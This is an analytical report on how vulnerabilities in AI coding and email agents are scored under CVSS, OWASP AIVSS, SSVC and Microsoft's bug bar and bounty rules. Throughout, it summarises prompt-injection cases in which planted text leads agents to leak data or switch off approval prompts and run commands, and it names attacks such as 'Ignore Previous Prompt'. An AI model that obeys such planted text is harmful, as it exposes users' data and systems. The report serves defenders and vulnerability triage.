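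Some of this reflects real differences between the products. An agent built with the Semantic Kernel framework may run on a server that strangers can reach, while Copilot runs on a developer's own computer.

But the Local rating also matches the route that Embrace The Red chose. The researcher planted the text in a source-code file because that was easiest to test with, and notes that it could also come from a web page, a GitHub issue or an outside tool's response. Microsoft doesn't explain its choice in the record. If the demonstrated route decided the rating, Microsoft scored the full achievable impact but took the attack vector from the demonstration.

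Cursor is a closer comparison to Copilot because both are coding agents that could change their own settings and then run commands without approval, and both records have three High impacts. Microsoft rated the Copilot attack as Local, with user interaction and an unchanged Scope. GitHub rated the Cursor attack as Network, with no user interaction and a changed Scope, but also with High complexity and Low privileges. Much of the gap between Copilot's 7.8 and Cursor's 8.5 could come from who scored them, though a developer comparing the two scores might conclude that Cursor had the worse flaw.

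The conditions for an attack on Semantic Kernel are narrower than its Base score of 9.9 might suggest. An attacker needs a way to influence the agent's input, and the agent must use a particular search feature with its default settings. The workaround listed in GCVE (2026) is to avoid using the affected data store in production. A company that never used the feature had nothing to fix. FIRST advises assuming a reasonable worst case when scoring libraries, which supports the high score for the framework, but each product built with it would need its own score.

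### Where NVD and the original scorer disagree

Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3, and NVD scored it 7.5. Both agreed that the attack works over a network, with low complexity, no privileges and no help from the user, and rated confidentiality High. They differed on Scope and integrity.

| EchoLeak, with the other answers unchanged | Integrity None | Integrity Low |
|---|---|---|
| Scope Unchanged | 7.5 (NVD) | 8.2 |
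| Scope Changed | 8.6 | 9.3 (Microsoft) |

Scope accounts for slightly more of the gap than integrity does. Either of NVD's two changes alone would have lowered the flaw's rating below Critical.

Neither scorer gives reasons in the record. The public description mentions only the disclosure of information, so NVD's None for integrity fits it better. Microsoft knows the product, though, and may have seen a way for an attacker to alter data but chosen not to describe it. Scope is harder to settle because it depends on whether the scorer sees the company's emails and documents as protected by their own access controls (Changed) or as part of the same service (Unchanged).

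NVD's lower score for EchoLeak is surprising because its policy is to assume the worst when a description leaves a question open, and EchoLeak's one-sentence description leaves both questions open.

For Cursor, the disagreement runs the other way. According to GCVE, NVD raised GitHub's High rating to a 9.8, which is Critical. NVD changed the attack complexity from High to Low, the privileges required from Low to None, and the Scope from Changed to Unchanged. GitHub's metric values produce a score of 8.5. The complexity change alone would raise that to 9.9, and the privileges change alone would raise it to 9.0. The Scope change alone would lower it to 7.5, so the gap between the two scores understates how much the assessments differed.

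GitHub's choice of High complexity has some support. According to the record, the attack works only if a certain settings file doesn't already exist, and the attacker may not control that. Cursor's advisory, quoted by SecurityWeek, also describes an attacker chaining the flaw with "a separate prompt injection vulnerability". On this view, Cursor's fault was the missing approval step, and the attacker still had to find a way to inject instructions. NVD's Low complexity makes more sense if you assume that attackers can nearly always inject text into an agent that reads outside content. The disagreement is partly about whether prompt injection is a separate flaw or a normal condition of using agents, which CVSS doesn't settle.

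The privileges rating may also depend on the route. An attacker who posts in a company's Slack workspace probably needs an account there, which fits Low, but someone who writes on a public page that Cursor reads doesn't need an account, which fits None.

NVD rated Scope as unchanged in both cases, while its other changes lowered EchoLeak's score and raised Cursor's. These two cases are not evidence that vendors generally understate severity or that NVD generally overstates it. NVD analysed the Semantic Kernel record in March 2026 but added no score of its own, so that record doesn't allow the same comparison.

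### Which score people see

Two of GitHub's listed scores don't match their vector strings. The Cursor string gives 8.5 and the Semantic Kernel string gives 9.9, as NVD shows, but GitHub lists 8.6 and 10. The cause may be rounding up the exploitability and impact subscores before combining them, which would produce both of GitHub's figures. The errors are too small to affect decisions about what to fix, but The Hacker News, SecurityWeek and SC Media all repeated the 8.6.

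The EchoLeak gap matters more because other databases pass on only one of the scores. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, shows 9.3 and Critical. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows 7.5 and High. A company with a rule to fix every Critical flaw within a few days might treat EchoLeak as urgent or not, depending on which site it checks. (In this case Microsoft fixed the service itself, but the same could happen with a product that customers must update.)

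Some scores have no official source. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* collects social media posts from May 2026 that rate the Copilot flaw 9.6, while Microsoft's record lists 7.8. The posts describe an attack through a pull request's description. Changing the attack vector to Network and the scope to Changed in Microsoft's vector string would produce 9.6, so somebody may have rescored the flaw for that route. Readers can't confirm this because the quoted posts include no vector string.

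### How far four records can go

These four records will make agent flaws look more severe than they are on average, because they were not chosen at random and severe flaws are more likely to become well known. Three involve widely used products and attracted press coverage or wide discussion, and the fourth comes from a Microsoft post meant to draw attention to this kind of flaw. The set also leaves out reports that never received a CVE number.

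*Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) examines GitHub security advisories, mainly to study fixes associated with AI tools. In its reference group of other advisories from the same months, 50.3 percent were High or Critical and 10.9 percent were Critical. Every score in the table of four flaws is High or Critical. If half of all agent flaws scored that high, four picked at random would all do so about one time in sixteen, so the result would be unusual but not extraordinary even without the selection. The reference group covers software in general, so it can't show whether agent flaws tend to score higher.

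All four records also use CVSS version 3.1. In the study's reference group, 26.5 percent of advisories had only a version 4.0 score, and scorers may handle agents differently under that version.

A high severity score is a poor guide to whether anyone will attack. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that a vulnerability will be exploited in the next 30 days. It gave EchoLeak about 7.2 percent in November 2026 and Cursor 1.8 percent in October. Semantic Kernel has the highest severity score of the four but had the lowest of these estimates, 0.1 percent in June. The comparison is rough because the dates differ. *Agents on the Patch Path* found the same mix of high severity and low exploitation probability in ordinary advisories.

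The records can't show whether a harmless payload lowers a score, because each flaw came with its own demonstration. Testing that would take an experiment in which assessors score the same flaw, some after reading a report where the exploit opens a calculator and others after reading one where it steals a file.

### Whether assessors agree with one another

Disagreements like those over EchoLeak are also common with ordinary software. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users and had each score four flaws under version 3.1. The flaws were of widespread types, such as cross-site scripting, where an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser. Participants were inconsistent on Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope. The Copilot and Cursor records also differ on these metrics, and the scorers of both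 EchoLeak and Cursor disagree on Scope.

Wunder and colleagues focused on these three metrics because experts in a pilot survey had found the others too dependent on context. Some of those experts said they couldn't rate privileges or impact without knowing the system. The study therefore doesn't show that assessors agree on impact. We have good reason to expect that they will often disagree about agents, because the damage depends on the agent's permissions and connected tools.

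Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again, and 68 percent of them gave different severity ratings. Some of these changes may have been small, since a tenth of a point can separate High from Critical. Still, Microsoft and NVD could disagree about a score even with the same interests and knowledge, because one person might give both scores at different times.

More experience would probably not solve this. In the study, correct scoring depended more on the metrics themselves than on an assessor's work experience or knowledge of the CVSS documents. Participants took about five minutes per assessment, and 30 percent had never read the documentation. Although 85 percent considered CVSS inconsistent, 80 percent found it useful.

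Wunder and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Allodi and others that left out the Scope metric because even the designers of CVSS disagreed about how to apply it. CVSS version 4.0 no longer includes Scope.

### Scoring attacks on the models themselves

An early attempt to apply CVSS to language models dates from December 2024, before any of the four records existed. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) used CVSS and three other rating systems to score 56 attacks from the research literature, eight of each of seven types. Three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI) generated the scores, and the researchers averaged them and reviewed the models' reasoning.

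The table below shows the scores for the eight prompt injection attacks. It leaves out AV:N, PR:N, I:H and A:N because all eight strings contain them.

| Attack | Answers that vary | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore Previous Prompt | AC:L/UI:N/S:U/C:N | 7.5 |
| Indirect Instruction Injection | AC:H/UI:R/S:U/C:L | 5.9 |
| Formalised Prompt Injection | AC:L/UI:N/S:U/C:L | 8.2 |
| Injection through file input | AC:H/UI:R/S:C/C:L | 6.9 |
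| Universal Prompt Injection | AC:L/UI:N/S:C/C:L | 9.3 |
| Virtual Prompt Injection | AC:H/UI:R/S:C/C:L | 6.9 |
| Chat History Tampering | AC:H/UI:R/S:U/C:L | 5.9 |
| JudgeDeceiver | AC:H/UI:N/S:U/C:L | 6.5 |

Universal Prompt Injection received 9.3, the same score Microsoft gave EchoLeak, but its integrity impact is High and its confidentiality impact Low, while EchoLeak's ratings are the reverse. Indirect injection, the general method behind EchoLeak, received only 5.9. The scores for Universal Prompt Injection and indirect injection mainly reflect the risk of corrupting a model's answers, which is reasonable for a chatbot, but they do not account for what an agent with access to a mailbox could leak.

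Ratings also depended on the system used. The indirect injection attack was Medium under CVSS but High under both DREAD, an older threat-rating method, and the OWASP Risk Rating. SSVC, which CISA also uses for its CVE assessments, recommends how urgently to act. For this attack, it recommended an immediate response.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that existing scoring systems can't adequately distinguish between attacks on language models, mostly because many of the answers hardly vary from one attack to another. Attack Vector, for example, was Network for 55 of the 56 attacks. This is weak evidence against CVSS, since nearly all of these attacks may work over a network. The final scores for prompt injection range from Medium to Critical, so CVSS separated those attacks to some extent. The researchers also suggested adding an attack's success rate to future scoring systems, which would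 help with agents that obey planted text only some of the time.

The study's use of language models as scorers is a bigger problem. The researchers checked the method on older CVEs that already had human scores, and the models' CVSS answers matched those scores for seven of the nine compared. But the models may have seen the published scores during training. The models also gave inconsistent answers about the same attack in separate conversations. GPT-4o first gave two attacks identical scores under one of the systems, then changed some of the scores after the researchers asked for distinct evaluations. Some of the measured variation may therefore come from the prompting.

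*Narratives Mislead* (2026) reports that language models misjudge CVSS severity in bug bounty reports. This is a reason for caution when a demonstration is harmless, because the claim of serious harm then depends largely on the researcher's written account.

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) argue in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* that CVSS can distinguish whole attack paths, although they accept that it struggles with single attacks on a model. They modelled a healthcare assistant connected to patient records and other tools, and mapped the steps an attacker would need for each of three goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking records or blocking access. They used CVSS to score how easy each step was and combined the results, while the attacker's goal determined the impact.

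In this method, the severity of a prompt injection that only prints a word depends on whether the injection completes a path to patient records or treatment decisions. Assessors should estimate achievable impact in much the same way, but the method requires a detailed model of one system, and Nagaraja and Bahsi had to assume how hard a step would be where no suitable CVE existed. A CNA scoring a product for all its customers rarely has that much detail.

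## How AIVSS adds the agent's powers to the score

CVSS has no metric for how powerful an agent is, so an analyst has to account for that when rating harm. OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes free guidance on software security, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which starts with a CVSS base score and raises it according to what the agent can do. The current version, 0.8, dates from 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

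OWASP reasons that an agent's abilities multiply the damage from an ordinary flaw. Its example is an SQL injection flaw with a base score of 8.0. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but OWASP considers it catastrophic in an agent that can read the data, work out what it means and email it to a competitor.

AIVSS accepts only version 4.0 base scores, so somebody would have to rescore the Copilot, EchoLeak, Cursor and Semantic Kernel flaws before applying it.

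### Ten questions about the agent

The assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors and adds up the results. The table paraphrases OWASP's rubric.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A human approves every action | Acts alone only in test environments or on minor tasks | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can make changes within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools, such as control of a cloud account |
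| Language | Takes only structured input | Uses natural language to look things up | Natural language determines which tools run |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses a few narrow signals | Bases decisions on broad information about its surroundings |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same action | Varies within strict limits | Varies widely, with weak limits |
| Opacity | Complete record of its decisions | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
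| Persistence | No memory | Remembers within a session | Remembers across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching between roles | Takes on roles freely while running |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Coordinates with one or two known agents | Belongs to a complex group of agents |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools, or write and run code |

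No factor asks what a demonstration did. A coding agent gets the full point for self-modification simply because it writes and runs code.

### From the factors to a score

Two formulas turn the factors into a score:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS base) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

Final score = (CVSS base + uplift) × mitigation factor

The uplift fills part of the gap between the base score and 10. The threat multiplier depends on whether anyone has demonstrated or used an exploit, and the mitigation factor lowers the score if the agent has good defences. The severity bands are the same as in CVSS.

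OWASP works through an example of prompt injection in which an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running online assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS base score is only 2.1, because the attack is difficult, requires a conversation and does little harm. The assistant gets a full point for language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification, half a point for autonomy and nothing for the rest, so its factor sum is 6.5. OWASP uses a threat multiplier of 0.97 and assumes no mitigation:

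Uplift = 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

Final score = 2.1 + 4.98 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1

The flaw's rating has risen from Low to High, although its effect is still some inaccurate answers from an assistant with no relevant tools. OWASP takes an uplift this large as a sign that the deployment is the main source of risk. It advises restricting the agent, for example by shortening its memory or adding human oversight, before working on a patch. That order makes sense for prompt injection if David C is right that it may never have a complete fix.

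### Two readings of one exploit

Suppose two assessors rate the same exploit, which opened a calculator. One counts only the effect of opening the calculator and gives a base score of 2.0, while the other counts what an attacker could do and gives 8.0. Both use a factor sum of 7 for the agent and a threat multiplier of 0.97, and both assume no mitigation. The table also includes a third assessor, who finds no impact.

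| What the assessor counts | CVSS base | Uplift | AIVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No impact | 0 | 6.79 | 6.8 (Medium) |
| What the calculator did | 2.0 (Low) | 5.43 | 7.4 (High) |
| What an attacker could do | 8.0 (High) | 1.36 | 9.4 (Critical) |

With these settings, the formula simplifies to 6.79 + 0.321 × base. Each point of CVSS severity therefore adds about a third of a point to the AIVSS score, and a six-point disagreement over the base score shrinks to about two points. Base scores from 0.5 to 6.7 come out as High, and higher ones as Critical.

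This helps if an assessor wrongly scored only the demonstration, because the uplift accounts for some of the danger that the base score missed. But the formula raises a correct 2.0 as much as a mistaken one. If another flaw in the same agent only lets an outsider change the colour of its window, and also has a base score of 2.0, it also gets 7.4.

The score of 6.8 for a flaw with a base score of 0 is harder to defend, because all of it comes from the agent and every harmless bug in that agent would get the same score. Such a flaw shouldn't have a CVE record at all, but OWASP's reporting format allows a base score of 0.0. OWASP could fix this by requiring a base score above zero.

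Scores are similarly compressed in OWASP's own ten examples, one for each category in its list of agent risks. Their CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4 and include three Medium ratings and one Low. Their AIVSS scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven Critical and three High. Only two flaws swap places, with base scores of 7.4 and 7.1, although OWASP says the uplift can significantly change the order in which a company should fix its flaws. The main effect is to push all the scores towards the top of the scale, which gives little help to an administrator who has to choose which flaws to fix first.

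The previous public version, 0.5, averaged the CVSS score and the agent score before applying the multipliers, so a low agent score could lower the rating of a severe flaw. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payments protocol for agents, applied version 0.5 to 48 threats. In one case, a base score of 8.9 became 6.3, which implies an agent score of about 4. With a factor sum of 4, the current formula would give 9.3. A change of version can therefore move a flaw from Medium to Critical even if the flaw and the agent stay the same. Version 0.5 would give the two calculator readings 4.4 and 7.3, which are further apart than the current 7.4 and 9.4.

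### Demonstrations, attacks and defences

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP makes 0.97 the default.

For the assessor with a base score of 2.0, these values give 7.6, 7.4 and 4.8. A demonstration that opens a calculator adds 2.6 points, and a later real attack adds only 0.2 more. A demonstration that stole files would get the same multiplier, so a harmless payload doesn't reduce the score at this step.

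OWASP treats a proof of concept almost like an attack because it considers the distance between the two "negligible", for two reasons. Prompt injections are often written in plain language, so an attacker has nothing to compile. Attackers also increasingly use AI agents to turn a proof of concept, or just a description of a flaw, into a working attack.

Both reasons concern how little work the attacker has left. They are plausible for an exploit that already runs commands, but weaker if the model would refuse a harmful payload. OWASP doesn't provide measurements of how often a harmless exploit can be adapted. The second reason also conflicts with the value OWASP assigns to theoretical flaws. If attackers can build an exploit from a description, halving the uplift because nobody has published a demonstration seems too large a reduction.

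The mitigation factor is 1.0 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones tested under realistic conditions. Spektion, a security vendor, gives an example with a base score of 6.0, a factor sum of 7 and partial mitigation. The score is 7.2, but it would be 8.7 if the agent had no defences.

OWASP goes no lower than 0.67 because it believes no defence can remove all the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour. The designers chose this value by consensus. OWASP calls it a "provisional anchor" and plans to adjust it once organisations report how well their defences work.

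Strong mitigation multiplies the whole score by 0.67, so no flaw with strong mitigation can score above 6.7, which is Medium. OWASP describes the CVSS score as a "baseline risk floor", but strong defences would lower its example of tool misuse from 9.9 to 6.6, below the base score of 9.4. The discount is also justified only if the defences cover the flaw being scored, and an exploit that bypassed an approval prompt is good evidence that the prompt shouldn't count.

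Some defences can also lower the score twice. If a company makes its agent ask a human before every action, the autonomy factor falls from 1 to 0. For the assessor with a base score of 8.0, this lowers the result from 9.4 to 9.2. Counting the same approval step as partial mitigation then lowers it further, to 7.6.

### Whether the factors describe the flaw

OWASP calls the uplift a "Vulnerability-Specific Score", but most of the rubric describes the agent rather than the flaw. For example, an agent may have long-term memory that a particular flaw doesn't involve. If assessors always score the whole agent, all its flaws will have the same factor sum, and the factors won't help rank them.

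The worked examples mix the two approaches. The online assistant gets 0 for tools because no tools are relevant to the attack, which suggests the assessor should count only the powers the flaw exposes. In another example, a criminal uses an agent to impersonate someone in a video call, and opacity gets a full point because the deception is hard to detect, a reason that has more to do with the attack than with the agent's logs.

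These choices matter most when the base score is low. Changing one factor from 0 to 1 adds 0.78 points to a base score of 2.0 but only 0.19 to a base score of 8.0. An assessor who scores only the harmless demonstration starts from a low base score, so the result depends heavily on ten further judgements.

The first prerequisite OWASP lists for using AIVSS is a detailed understanding of the system, including its tools, memory and connections to other agents. A company rating its own agents may have that knowledge, but a vendor scoring a product for all its customers usually doesn't. So AIVSS suits a company's internal list of risks better than a CVE record.

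### Counting the same harm twice

CVSS version 4.0 includes questions about harm to other systems. OWASP tells assessors to answer them by considering everything a hijacked agent can reach through its tools and other agents. Assessors then give points for tools and multi-agent connections, which counts much of the same reach twice.

OWASP's tool misuse example counts the agent's access to internal development tools twice. Because of that access, the assessor rates harm to other systems as High in all three CVSS impact questions, then adds a full point for tools and another for multi-agent connections. Removing both points would lower the final score only from 9.9 to 9.8, because the base score of 9.4 leaves little room for an increase. The duplication has more effect when the base score is lower.

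The uplift is therefore easiest to justify when the base score leaves out the agent's powers. An analyst who follows FIRST's rule on achievable impact has already counted them, so adding the uplift counts some of the harm twice. AIVSS would be more consistent if it either excluded the agent's powers from the base score or dropped the factors that duplicate them.

Unreliable behaviour has the opposite problem, since it can both lower and raise the score. In the online assistant example, the attack needs much trial and error, so CVSS complexity is High and the base score falls. The assistant's varied responses also get a full point for non-determinism, which raises the uplift. Unpredictable agents can do unexpected damage, but an attack that often fails is less useful to a criminal. The formula offers no reason why one effect should outweigh the other.

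### Where the weights come from

AIVSS gives every factor the same weight, so long-term memory counts as much as unrestricted access to a cloud account. This makes the score easy to calculate, but OWASP offers no evidence that the two factors contribute equally to harm. FIRST at least had experts compare groups of answers when it designed CVSS version 4.0.

In December 2025, OWASP asked its contributors to rank the ten risk categories. They considered access control violations the most severe, closely followed by unsafe interaction with critical systems and goal manipulation, which covers prompt injection. OWASP describes the survey as external validation, though the respondents had contributed to the project. It also argues that the results support weighted scoring, but the survey didn't produce weights for the ten factors.

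The worked examples don't follow the survey either. Goal manipulation was near the top of the survey but has the lowest of the ten AIVSS scores. This doesn't refute the formula, since each example describes a single scenario and a worse prompt injection would score higher, but it means the survey can't be used as evidence that the scores are right.

A more basic objection is that the AIVSS formula subtracts the CVSS score from 10 and multiplies the remainder, which assumes that equal gaps between scores mean equal differences in severity. *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, an online tool that combines AIVSS factors with CVSS ratings, treats CVSS scores as ranked labels, so a 5 is worse than a 2, but the gap between them needn't equal the gap between a 4 and a 7. OWASP accepts much the same about its own scores and warns assessors not to average them or read much into the decimals.

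The online tool instead pairs each flaw with the agent factors it affects and sorts the pairs, putting confirmed factors first and then ordering by CVSS severity. It drops flaws with no CVSS impact, which avoids the 6.8. However, it doesn't correct the score if an assessor rated only the calculator payload. A base score of 2.0 stays Low, and the flaw ranks below every flaw in that agent with a higher rating and a confirmed factor.

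### Giving more weight to observed evidence

AISSI, an index from the AI security vendor PointGuard, favours observed evidence over hypothetical worst cases. OWASP's default does nearly the reverse, treating a demonstration almost like an attack. A harmless demonstration should score lower on an index like AISSI than a theft from a real company, even if both used the same flaw.

Other people can check observed evidence, whereas an assessor who imagines everything a powerful agent might do can justify a high score for almost any flaw. But researchers who follow the rules on testing produce very little evidence of harm, so the index could give a dangerous flaw a low rating until the first victim reports harm. The index seems better suited to ranking incidents after they happen than to deciding which newly reported flaw to fix first.

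### A decision instead of a score

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead of a numerical score. The assessor answers a few questions, and the answers lead to a recommendation about how urgently to act. CISA's version has four possible decisions and considers what exploitation would do to the particular organisation. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), a study of four scoring systems, includes a table of how an organisation's mission and public well-being can combine to determine impact. If the mission is essential, the impact is High even when harm to the public would be minimal.

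OWASP is working on an SSVC method for agents, which it intends companies to use alongside AIVSS. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, has drafted such a method in *AIVSS*. The outcome depends on whether exploitation is absent, publicly demonstrated or active, how powerful the agent is, and how much of the organisation a compromise would affect. The four possible outcomes are defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle (sooner than the normal schedule) and immediate.

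The agent's power has three levels. A "copilot" works under close human oversight and is not allowed to run code, a "specialist" acts with considerable autonomy in one field, and a "prime mover" can direct other systems and change its own logic. GitHub Copilot was able to run commands, so it would not count as a copilot here despite its name. Rating it as a specialist with a publicly demonstrated flaw would give the following results.

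| Effect of a compromise | No public demonstration | Public demonstration | Active attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained, such as one user's data | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Significant, such as a major business function | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Critical, such as the organisation's survival | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |

The draft gives real attacks much more weight than AIVSS does. A public demonstration changes the outcome in three of the draft's nine combinations of agent power and organisational effect, and moving from a demonstration to active attacks changes it in eight. In AIVSS, most of the score increase comes with the demonstration.

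As in AIVSS, the payload makes no difference. A public demonstration counts whether it opens a calculator or steals a file, and a well-known method of exploitation counts too. Prompt injection is arguably well known enough to qualify before anyone demonstrates it on a particular product. Under the draft's definition, "none" requires that there be no public proof of concept. CISA rated the Copilot flaw "none" despite the public demonstration, which suggests that assessors may need clearer guidance on whether a researcher's blog post counts.

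The agent factors in the draft describe the whole system. Under CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level*, organisations assess an agent's power once and again after major changes, rather than for every flaw. The answers to twelve questions about the agent feed into three smaller tables, which together determine its level. ahouseholder (2025), in *[WIP] AIVSS SSVC 0.1 draft*, explains that a single table would have needed more than half a million rows.

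A decision tree still depends on judgement. Two assessors could disagree about whether a hijacked coding agent threatens one developer's files or the whole company's source code, and in the table that can move the outcome from scheduled to out-of-cycle. But a manager can see the disagreement in one answer and question it, whereas the ten factors and two multipliers in AIVSS can hide it. The AIVSS draft is also unfinished and has no introduction yet.

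## How vendors decide what a report is worth

Before a flaw enters the CVE catalogue, the vendor has usually rated its severity under its own rules and, if it runs a bounty programme, decided how much to pay the finder. The rating and the payment don't always depend on the same test. Microsoft rates severity by what an attacker could do, but its bounty terms call for a demonstrated impact. A researcher whose exploit only opens a calculator could therefore get a high severity rating and still have to argue for payment.

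### Microsoft's bug bar for AI

In CyberWire's *The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast 7.17.24* (2024), Andrew Paverd of Microsoft said the company needs a bug bar for AI because a bounty programme has to start with a clear definition of a bug. He said researchers and the company also need a common language for what a flaw affects and how severe it is.

Microsoft files prompt injection under "inference manipulation", which covers ways of changing a model's response to individual requests without changing the model itself. The rating depends on what the injection lets an attacker do.

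| What an attacker can do | Help needed from the user | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on their behalf | None | Critical |
| The same | Some, such as one click | Important |
| Influence what the model writes | – | Content-related issue, with no severity rating |

These describe the impact an attacker could achieve, regardless of the researcher's payload. Microsoft's labels for two of the flaws scored earlier fit the table. Microsoft rated EchoLeak Critical because it needed no click, and the Copilot flaw Important because it needed a developer to ask about a file.

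The bar doesn't define "privileged". If the word covers anything the agent does with another user's permissions, opening a calculator on that user's machine qualifies. If it covers only actions that need special rights, opening a calculator wouldn't qualify, but the ability to run other commands still might. The Important label on the Copilot flaw fits both readings, because Embrace The Red also demonstrated remote control of the machine.

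Microsoft's bar has no Moderate or Low row for prompt injection. An injection that makes an agent do something trivial for another user must therefore count as either a privileged action, which is at least Important, or a content issue, which has no severity. Microsoft says it also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, which may let its staff choose a rating in between.

In its bug bar for online services, Microsoft bases severity on the data that "could be accessed". It classes customer and payment data as Highly Confidential, which goes with Critical ratings, and puts confidential source code in the class that goes with Important. For example, a cross-site scripting flaw that can compromise a visitor's session tokens, which keep the visitor logged in, is Critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything, while one that runs on public pages without exposing private data is Moderate.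 A researcher could demonstrate either flaw with the same alert box, so the demonstration alone isn't enough to determine the rating.

The third row of the AI table is harder to defend. The job candidate in David C's example, who hides a line in a CV, only influences what the recruiter's model writes. Microsoft would probably call that a content issue, even if the recruiter hires the candidate because of it. Yet such decisions do affect the bar's rating for poisoned training data, which is Critical if people use the model to make decisions that affect other users and Low if the tampering affects only the attacker. Poisoning can corrupt every answer a model gives, whereas an injection usually corrupts one. That is a good reason to rate poisoning higher, but it doesn't explain why the recruiter's decision doesn't affect the rating when the cause is an injection.

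### When an ordinary feature does the damage

Many agent exploits rely on a feature that works as intended. In the Copilot and Cursor cases, planted text changed the agent's settings so that it ran commands without asking. A vendor could call this an unwanted change to a settings file, which sounds minor, and say that the product is meant to run commands.

Under its bug bar for Windows, Microsoft rates a flaw as a more serious class if an attacker can combine it with by-design behaviour to get the effect of that class. Changing an application's important settings without the user's consent is rated Important, while running arbitrary code remotely is rated Critical unless the user has to do a lot to make it happen. A settings change that lets commands run unattended would therefore be rated as code execution.

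This rule helps researchers with harmless demonstrations, because they need to prove only the part that is broken. If the vendor's documentation explains that a setting lets the agent run any command, a researcher who shows that planted text can switch the setting on has proved most of the case. The AI bug bar doesn't contain this rule, but it often leads to the same result because it rates an injection by what it allows. A written rule would still leave less to argue about, since nearly everything a hijacked agent does, including sending email and editing files, is by-design behaviour.

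The Windows and AI bars also differ in how much user interaction it takes to lower a rating. On the AI bar, one click lowers a flaw from Critical to Important. On the Windows bar, clicking a link, previewing an email or opening a file without a warning doesn't lower the rating. Only "extensive" interaction does, such as typing in a web address or clicking through a dialog box that asks for a decision, and even then code execution stays at least Important.

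The developer in the Copilot demonstration asked about a file, which seems closer to opening one than to clicking through a warning, so the flaw might be Critical on the Windows bar. The difference in rating comes from each bar's limit on user interaction, not from the calculator payload.

Microsoft doesn't consider how good a warning is, or how likely people are to click through it, when it applies the Windows bar. A vendor that rated agent flaws the same way would give a lower rating to a flaw behind an approval prompt, even if most users approved every command without reading it. CVSS version 4.0 lowers the score much less for a prompt, by a tenth of a point in the calculator case.

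### What Microsoft pays for

Microsoft pays $100 to $30,000 for flaws in its consumer Copilot, which is available on the web, in the Edge browser, in its own apps, and on WhatsApp and Telegram. GitHub Copilot isn't covered, so the calculator flaw is only an illustration here.

The terms require reports to "demonstrate a qualifying security impact". This more likely means that researchers must prove what control the attacker gains and may then argue what harm could follow. The same terms describe the programme's goal as finding flaws with a "demonstrable" impact, and Microsoft's current checklist for reports includes what an attacker *could* accomplish. If the proof of concept itself must cause the harm, one that only opens a calculator would not qualify. Microsoft could remove the doubt by confirming the first reading.

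Two of the exclusions are easy to justify on this reading. Someone who injects instructions into their own chatbot without affecting anyone else hasn't crossed a boundary, and no code runs when a model only generates text that looks like a program's output. Microsoft also excludes leaks of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a vendor gives its model.

Microsoft may also decline to pay for categories of flaw for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". This exclusion is much less predictable, because a company working on general defences against prompt injection could apply it to a large share of injection reports. The exclusion affects only the bounty, so a flaw could be rated Critical and earn no bounty.

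In a month-long programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2026, Microsoft also excluded flaws in insecurely designed agents created by users. Researchers often build the agent they attack, as Microsoft's own team did with its hotel-search agent. Under such a rule, they have to show that the flaw is in the vendor's code and not in the agent they built around it.

Microsoft has changed the Copilot bounty programme several times since 2024. In November 2024 it deleted the programme's own list of accepted vulnerabilities and referred researchers to the AI bug bar. It then announced payments of up to $5,000 for Moderate flaws in *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI bounty program* (2025), reasoning that these can also have significant implications. In September 2025 it removed model manipulation, which includes poisoned training data, from the award table. The latest change, in October 2026,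 concerns report quality.

### How much a good report is worth

Microsoft (2026) now classes each report as Complete or Not Complete, instead of grading its quality as High, Medium or Low. A Complete report must include clear steps to reproduce the flaw and a reliable, minimised proof of concept. It must also name the type of flaw and the affected version, analyse the cause as far as possible, and explain the conditions for an attack and what an attacker could accomplish. Some kinds of flaw require further evidence. Microsoft judges completeness on the first submission, so a researcher who adds a missing element later may still be paid less.

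Microsoft assesses severity separately from a report's completeness, but completeness affects the award, as two kinds of flaw from the Copilot programme show. "Before" refers to reports submitted before 20 October 2026.

| Type and severity | Before: High / Medium / Low quality | Now: Complete | Now: Not Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection, Critical | $30,000 / $20,000 / $10,000 | $30,000 | $3,000 |
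| Code injection, Important | $20,000 / $15,000 / $10,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Code injection, Moderate | $5,000 / $3,000 / $1,000 | $5,000 | $500 |
| Inference manipulation, Critical | $8,000 / $5,000 / $2,000 | $8,000 | $800 |
| Inference manipulation, Important | $4,000 / $2,500 / $1,250 | $4,000 | $400 |
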